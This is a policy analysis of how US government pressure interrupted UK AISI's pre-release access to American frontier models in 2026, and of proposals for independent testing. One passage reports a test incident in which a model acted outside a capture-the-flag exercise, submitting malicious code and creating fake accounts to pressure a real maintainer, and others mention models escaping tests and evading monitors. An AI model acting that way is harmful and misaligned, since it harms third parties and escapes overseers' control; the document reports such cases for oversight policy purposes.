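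It makes some sense for the US government to want to repair its own networks before anyone abroad gets a model that is good at finding software flaws. But this reason is much stronger for a restricted model than for one that goes on general sale. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it matched or beat the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation the company reported, though Anthropic had set its safeguards more cautiously than usual. After the release, British criminals could presumably buy access. By then a delay would mainly have denied UK AISI early access and a version with the safeguards off.

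### What happened with Mythos 5.1

The day after Politico's story, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI for the second time in a month. The earlier model was Mythos 5.1, launched on 1 September. The Financial Times had reported that Anthropic gave it to US organisations but not to UK AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among US developers.

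Anthropic bypassed UK AISI before a release for the first time with Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic built the model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and supplied it only to users it had vetted. It had two vetting schemes, and had developed the one for life scientists with the US government.

"Declined" may give the wrong impression of what Anthropic did. In its launch announcement, the company wrote that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government to expand access" to partners at home and abroad. This suggests Anthropic was waiting for permission. However, it didn't mention UK AISI in those sentences, and it declined to comment when Politico asked about the request.

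Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, goes further and writes that a White House order prompted Anthropic to hold the model back. This barely fits the dates, since he places the order in September and Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September. The White House may have made its request earlier than he thought, or Anthropic may have had a separate understanding with officials about this model. Anthropic may also have guessed what officials wanted, since the government had cut off foreign access to the previous generation in June.

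The reported UK test of GPT-6 Astra is hard to reconcile with the official's claim about "every new frontier model". OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and Jones reports that UK AISI tested it that week. OpenAI rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity, so any worry about US systems should have applied to it at least as strongly as to Mythos 5.1. The official's claim can still be true if US agencies had already finished with Astra. Otherwise the White House made an exception, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

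It is less clear what access UK AISI had to the models released on 22 September: Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly counts Opus 5.5 as withheld in referring to a "second time". According to Stan, Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far, but Stan's only example of a withheld model is Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that external evaluators "including" Frontier Design and METR tested the model before release. That wording doesn't rule out UK AISI, although Anthropic had usually been willing to name it. The press reports don't establish whether UK AISI received Sol or Luna, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

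### Distrust, obedience or haste

Anthropic might have distrusted UK AISI, which had given it a reason to that summer. In July the institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as they normally did, and the cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press a software maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) wrote that the incident was serious but caused no real-world harm.

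UK AISI published its first report on the incident on 4 August, four weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out. Neither the White House nor any company is known to have given concern about containment as a reason for keeping stronger models from the institute, though either could reasonably have wanted to see improvements first. The companies' behaviour doesn't suggest that this was their reason. OpenAI let the institute test Astra a month after the report. Anthropic and UK AISI each investigated why the model had behaved as it did, and published their findings together on 23 October. Both companies had also had models escape from their own tests that summer, so they were poorly placed to demand stricter containment from the institute.

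The institute has since stopped leaving internet access on by default and has improved its monitoring and its sandboxes (the closed environments in which it tests models). These changes might have made it easier for officials to restore its access to new models, though nobody has reported that they were a condition.

Commercial haste is the weakest explanation in Anthropic's case. METR (2026) had Opus 5.5 for ten business days before the release and tried it on five research tasks, so Anthropic had time for outside testers and chose which ones to use. A full attack on a model's safeguards can take longer than two weeks, so UK AISI might not have finished its usual work in that time, but it could have started. Anthropic also gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations and left out foreign ones, whereas a company in a hurry would have skipped outsiders in general. Haste remains possible for Sol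 and Luna, because so little is known about who tested them.

The explanation that fits best is that Anthropic was obeying the US government. This explains why nationality decided who got Mythos 5.1, and why Anthropic wrote about coordinating with officials. It doesn't require any ill feeling towards the British, because after its experience in June, Anthropic would probably have gone along with a request even if it thought UK AISI's testers were the best in the world.

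The explanation doesn't account for Astra, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's politics. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments to "pace the frontier", as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and the company advertised Opus 5.5 as its first release since that call. A company that wants governments to slow AI down would normally want more of them to see its models. If Anthropic argued with the White House about UK AISI, it did so in private.

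### The British response and the reversal

British officials responded mildly in public. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that his institute did not have Mythos 5.1. The Cabinet Office said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but this hardly addressed the news that Anthropic had just left it out. Ministers had little to gain from a quarrel, because they needed the company and the White House to change course and could not compel either to do so. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reported a stronger reaction in Britain, where people feared that Washington alone would review frontier AI.

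The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give Britain early access to new models without getting into trouble with their government, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Reuters got no immediate response from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic.

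Butcher's summary of the Telegraph story credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. This is plausible, but it is also the account a British minister would prefer. The US agencies may have finished their reviews, in which case the companies could have shared those models anyway. Reuters perceived a softer US position on international AI safety, and Trump's AI task force had said two days earlier that developers must report security incidents.

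Britain doesn't seem to have agreed to stay quiet about regulation in exchange for the reversal. Narayan was due to give a speech in London the next day warning that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, while Trump was arguing that they should largely regulate themselves.

According to Butcher, the reversal covered unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Politico had named only the first two in September. Either the request was wider than Politico knew, or the Telegraph was describing the institute's usual suppliers. The White House has published neither the request nor the reversal, so outsiders can't tell whether British testers may now work at the same time as American ones or must still test after them.

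Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days for the interruption is the time between the two newspaper stories. The actual gap was probably longer. Mythos 5.1 launched 40 days before the Telegraph's report, and UK AISI would normally have received it some time before launch. A newspaper's report that the companies may share models also doesn't show when UK AISI next received one.

### What UK AISI had by December

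Two reports from UK AISI show that it regained much of its access. The first, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), appeared on 1 December. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute built as its hardest cyber test, with stronger security than its earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

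UK AISI ran both models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer can't do, so OpenAI must have helped. The results alone don't show that the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, because OpenAI could have supplied that version afterwards. The institute wrote that it expected to test other companies' models in future, so the report isn't a comparison between developers.

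AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published the next day, is better evidence. It draws on what the institute calls "our pre-deployment testing". One of the models tested was a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic had withheld the previous model in this family from the institute, but it shared this one even though the institute's tests of Mythos 5 had gone wrong in July. This suggests that distrust of UK AISI either was not behind the decision in September or did not last.

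The newest model in that report appears only under a code name, Derwent, and the institute did not disclose who made it. The secrecy protects a developer that doesn't want rivals to know what it is working on.

| Model | Release | UK AISI's access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | None before release | Financial Times report, retold by Jones |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Tested in the week of release; later with cyber safeguards off | Jones; AISI |
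| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly none before release, but unconfirmed | Kelly |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Not established | OpenAI was subject to the White House request |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By December 2026 | Cyber safeguards off; timing not established | AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Pre-release version, safeguards off | 凤凰网科技 |
| "Derwent" | Not disclosed | Tested under a code name | 凤凰网科技 |

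OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore giving the institute sensitive versions of their models again within two months of the reversal. There is less evidence about Google DeepMind, and most of it comes from the Telegraph's account.

### Depending on two kinds of goodwill

Before September, UK AISI's obvious weakness was that a developer could refuse to share a model. The episode showed that a developer that wants to share may also stop because a third party objects, in this case the White House, which has signed none of the agreements between the institute and the companies. UK AISI still advertises "priority access to top models" on its website, but that access now depends on the US government as well as the developers. A stronger relationship with Anthropic's safety team would not necessarily have helped in September.

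Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. A British law giving it the power to demand models would help more against a reluctant company than against a reluctant White House. Under such a law, Britain would have told Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1 while the White House asked it not to. Anthropic could have complied with both by keeping the model out of Britain, which is roughly what it did without the law.

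The UK has some bargaining power because its testers have found many faults in American models' safeguards. When the White House delays British testing, American companies may have to wait longer to learn about faults in their products, which American customers also use. This gives the US a practical reason to restore the institute's access, although no official is known to have mentioned it.

The dependence also matters for the institute's independence, because it now has a reason to avoid annoying the White House. CAISI has published no separate assessment of an American model, so the public relies heavily on UK AISI for government findings about them, and a delay in British access can also delay what the public learns. The institute has shown no sign of timidity so far. In the week around the start of December it reported that two American models could break into its hardest test network,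 and its directors sent their warning to the prime minister. Those findings were awkward for the companies, but UK AISI has not had to publish anything that directly embarrassed the Trump administration, which would be a harder test.

### Did the security remit make it look foreign?

An official in Washington could easily see UK AISI as part of another country's security apparatus. AISI says on its website that it evaluates risks to national security, among other things, and shares findings with allies. It consulted GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre when designing its recent cyber tests, and its director until August also came from GCHQ. Giving AISI a model that can break into networks, with the safeguards off, looks a little like giving it to British intelligence, a worry that would not arise with a university laboratory studying biased outputs.

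However, the reason the US official gave was that the companies were American, not that the institute was too close to British spies. That reason would apply equally to a foreign institute with "safety" in its name. It also fits the June directive against Anthropic, which covered every foreign national, even a French engineer in Anthropic's office, and so was clearly not aimed at intelligence agencies.

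The timing also suggests that the security remit did not prompt the request, because UK AISI's access to OpenAI's models had grown under that remit. By September, the models had become better at hacking and the White House had become more interested in controlling who got them first. Even under its old name, UK AISI would have been a part of the British state asking for a dangerous American product.

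Comparing UK AISI's access with that of Apollo Research, a private British firm that tests frontier models, could help separate the two explanations. If Apollo received new models in September while UK AISI did not, the White House probably objected to foreign governments in particular. If both lost access, it objected to foreign testers in general. The press reports covered only UK AISI.

The security remit didn't earn UK AISI an exemption, but it may have helped the British case for restoring access, since an institute that works on cyber-attacks and weapons is easier to present to the Trump administration as a useful ally than one that works on bias. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI could be an "honest broker" partly because it belongs to neither AI superpower, but in September that also put it behind the US agencies in the queue for new models.

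## Proposals to protect the independence of model testing

No law protects either institute's testing. Between April and September 2026, the White House reportedly pushed out a CAISI director after four days, told the centre to stop publishing its reports and delayed British testing of American models, without needing anyone's permission. Several bills in Congress would change some of this, and Anthropic and OpenAI have made their own arrangements with private evaluators.

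### Writing CAISI into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would give CAISI a statutory basis for the first time. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none on 25 June 2026. The bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20m a year for it from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

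That is twice what Congress gave CAISI for 2026, but less than the $27m the White House requested for 2027 and about a quarter of what IFP estimates the centre needs. Congress would also have to appropriate the money separately. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100m, which he then withdrew. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stops new bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

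Many of the protections in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) are for developers. Under the bill's 16 June text, information a company gave CAISI would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. CAISI could publish it only with the company's consent, and no government in the US could use it to regulate the company's related activities. A developer worried about its test results reaching the export-control office would have good reason to welcome these protections. But they probably wouldn't have helped Anthropic in June, because by the company's account the government was acting on a jailbreak that somebody else had reported.

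The consent rule could also undermine the bill's publication clause, which lets the director publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". The clause formally takes that decision away from the White House, but the drafters didn't specify whether CAISI's results for an unreleased model count as information belonging to the company that supplied it. If they do, CAISI would need OpenAI's permission to publish results for an unreleased OpenAI model, while it could still publish evaluations of DeepSeek's models without permission because it can download them. This would give a legal basis to the imbalance in CAISI's current public record.

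The director would be no harder to dismiss than before. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the text sets no term of office or limits on removal. A director who published something the White House disliked could lose the job as quickly as Collin Burns did.

The bill would do more to address CAISI's lack of influence. It would require the White House to include CAISI's director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and it would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The director would then take part in meetings like those about Anthropic's models, although the other participants would not have to follow the director's advice.

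The law would expire after five years. It would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study whether CAISI should leave NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety.

Unanimous support in committee hasn't produced a law. None of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In February, four senators from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, their own bill to codify CAISI, MeriTalk reported. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

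### Licensing outside auditors

Obernolte has also drafted a much larger bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the bill would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. It would also authorise $100m a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees to large developers and their auditors.

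CAISI would license those auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organisations. Every frontier developer with more than $500m in revenue would have to hire one to check whether the developer followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the sponsors chose private auditors because they consider them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Transformer pointed out that the companies would not have to carry out their auditors' recommendations.

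Leaving NIST would give CAISI more standing within the Commerce Department but probably not more independence, because NIST has a scientific reputation to protect and provides at least some distance from the commerce secretary. The licensing role could also make developers more careful about what they volunteer to CAISI, because it would oversee their auditors.

The sponsors had not introduced the draft by July. It would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, and Transformer wrote that this clause had "all but killed its chances" in the current Congress by alienating most Democrats. The sponsors then began to introduce parts of it separately. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that one part, the FRONTIER Act, covers audits and transparency. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic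 sponsors. They introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees that day.

The FRONTIER Act would give the job of licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) doesn't mention CAISI. So the bill with the strongest rules on outside scrutiny would leave CAISI's own testing voluntary, as it is now.

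The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers, those with over $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years, to give a licensed auditor unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The auditor would report at least every six months and describe any limits the company had placed on its work. It would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for changes before officials saw it.

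The developer would still choose its auditor and presumably pay for the work, which weakens the proposal. For a separate yearly audit of compliance, the bill bans financial interests between developer and auditor and any payment that depends on the result. An auditor hoping for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient. The under secretary could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence from the industry, but the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, so an auditor might also worry about upsetting the administration.

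The bill would also limit the government's power to restrict models. The commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, defined by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage. The secretary would have to state the basis for each order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary had to justify it. Anthropic received none of these protections in June. The procedure would be the only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could still avoid it by using export controls and describing their concern as something else.

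### A legal footing for the British institute

In Britain the argument is mostly about access to models. Parliament has not passed the compulsory testing law that Peter Kyle promised in early 2025. By autumn 2026 ministers sounded keener on regulating AI, but none is known to have proposed letting UK AISI demand access to a model. The government therefore seems to think that AI needs more rules but that the institute's testing can remain voluntary. Taylor asked in October 2026 whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

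A legal power to demand models would help UK AISI with a company like Google, which shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it. It would do little if the White House asks American companies to wait. It might also worsen the institute's relationship with developers, because a company under compulsion might have its lawyers send only what the statute required. A law could hardly force a company to be as helpful as OpenAI was when the institute tested its biological safeguards in 2025.

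A statute could also protect the institute from ministers, which access agreements can't do. Parliament could, for example, fix the director's term or require the institute to publish its findings after a set delay. This protection would be useful even if developers shared everything, because UK AISI has now moved into the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make UK AISI less dependent on early access to models. Other countries' institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, already use Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running tests. They want the institute to build on this by supporting British firms that evaluate AI and by helping to set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify firms that met those requirements. The US government couldn't easily interrupt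 this work, but the institute would need a wider mandate. It would also be helping to promote the British evaluation industry while helping to judge its quality, a conflict similar to the one in CAISI's remit but smaller.

### Research centres between the testers and the deciders

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models cross a secret threshold for hacking ability. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists objected that the director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

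The group proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities and non-profits run these centres on long-term government contracts. The group's examples include centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. A centre would assess a developer's model and report to the agencies, where officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The federal government already approves cloud-computing services in a similar way.

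The centres are well placed to be independent of developers because their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies they would assess. They also have secure buildings and technical staff, which would keep down the cost of adding an outside assessment. Time might be a bigger problem than cost, because the assessment would take up some of the government's 30 days with the model.

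The centres are much less independent of the security agencies. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, and the federation counts the centres' working relationships with the agencies as an advantage. A centre that depends on Pentagon contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark was poor. If it did, the disagreement would presumably be classified. The proposal would probably make the NSA's decisions more accurate, but outsiders would still have to take them on trust.

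The federation's second proposal, which would do more for outsiders, is for NIST to publish criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" after consulting the NSA and CISA. Nobody outside the process now knows why one hospital network or bank might qualify and another might not. Published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot and could settle whether a foreign body such as UK AISI is eligible. The criteria wouldn't have changed what happened to Anthropic in June, because the government didn't act under the order.

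### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the non-profit METR had started work. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

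METR's team at Anthropic has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026) describes the terms in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR's staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

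This is a large improvement on the year before, when METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. That review depended on METR knowing what to ask for. A person with a laptop inside the company can also come across things nobody thought to mention.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Depending on how the contracts define it, "confidential" could cover far more than Anthropic's categories. But having four groups makes it less likely that a problem will go unreported because one group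 overlooks it or is friendly with the staff. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

| Evaluators | What they can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, and conversations with staff | METR, subject to redactions in narrow categories |
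| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within each group's agreed scope | The assessors, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| UK AISI | Unreleased models, often with safeguards off; safeguard designs; for some models, full written reasoning | Terms unpublished; the institute publishes some findings and has used a code name to protect a developer |
| CAISI | Unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards | Terms unpublished; the White House reportedly stopped its reports in June 2026 |

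Anthropic probably now shares more with METR than with any government about how the company works. Neither institute is known to have staff working inside a developer and reading internal discussions as they happen. METR's team is therefore far better placed than UK AISI to watch how Anthropic uses AI to build its next models, which is the subject that most worries UK AISI's directors.

The difference is smaller for access to the models, since Anthropic has given both institutes versions of Claude with no protections. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, when the British institute reportedly couldn't, but the White House's request is a better explanation for that than any preference for private testers.

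Anthropic also did not present the arrangement as a way around governments, and pointed out that it had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The administration that reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments has therefore encouraged private groups to examine the same companies. A developer might still find a private evaluator such as METR less threatening than a government one, because it can hold METR to a contract and METR can't impose export controls.

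A month before Anthropic announced the details, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He also quoted METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He wrote that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

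Anthropic's terms give METR some independence, since it can publish without permission and complain about redactions. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but the comparison fails on the most important point, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners and Anthropic can end METR's access. Doing so would embarrass Anthropic publicly, which may be enough to deter it in ordinary times. That is less reassuring when independence matters most, after METR has found something that could delay a valuable product.

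Staffing looks easier to fix. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71m in six months, nearly five times CAISI's funding for the year, though donors may pay it over a longer period. It also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed its public systems in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a small non-profit that knows a developer's secrets is an attractive target. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said access is useful only if the evaluators are expert and others can repeat their tests, EconoTimes reported. Her company is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, so she has a stake in the matter, but she is right that six people's impressions of a company are hard to check.

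More money won't give private evaluators classified knowledge. METR's team can see how Anthropic decides that a model is safe enough to release, but without clearances it can't check a model's answers about nuclear weapons or tell whether a foreign intelligence service already uses a particular hacking technique. The federally funded centres are better placed to do both. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed auditor subcontract specialised parts of its work, so in principle an auditor could hire one of these centres. But the agreements that keep the centres independent of the industry also restrict their work for anyone except the government, so the Pentagon would probably have to agree first.
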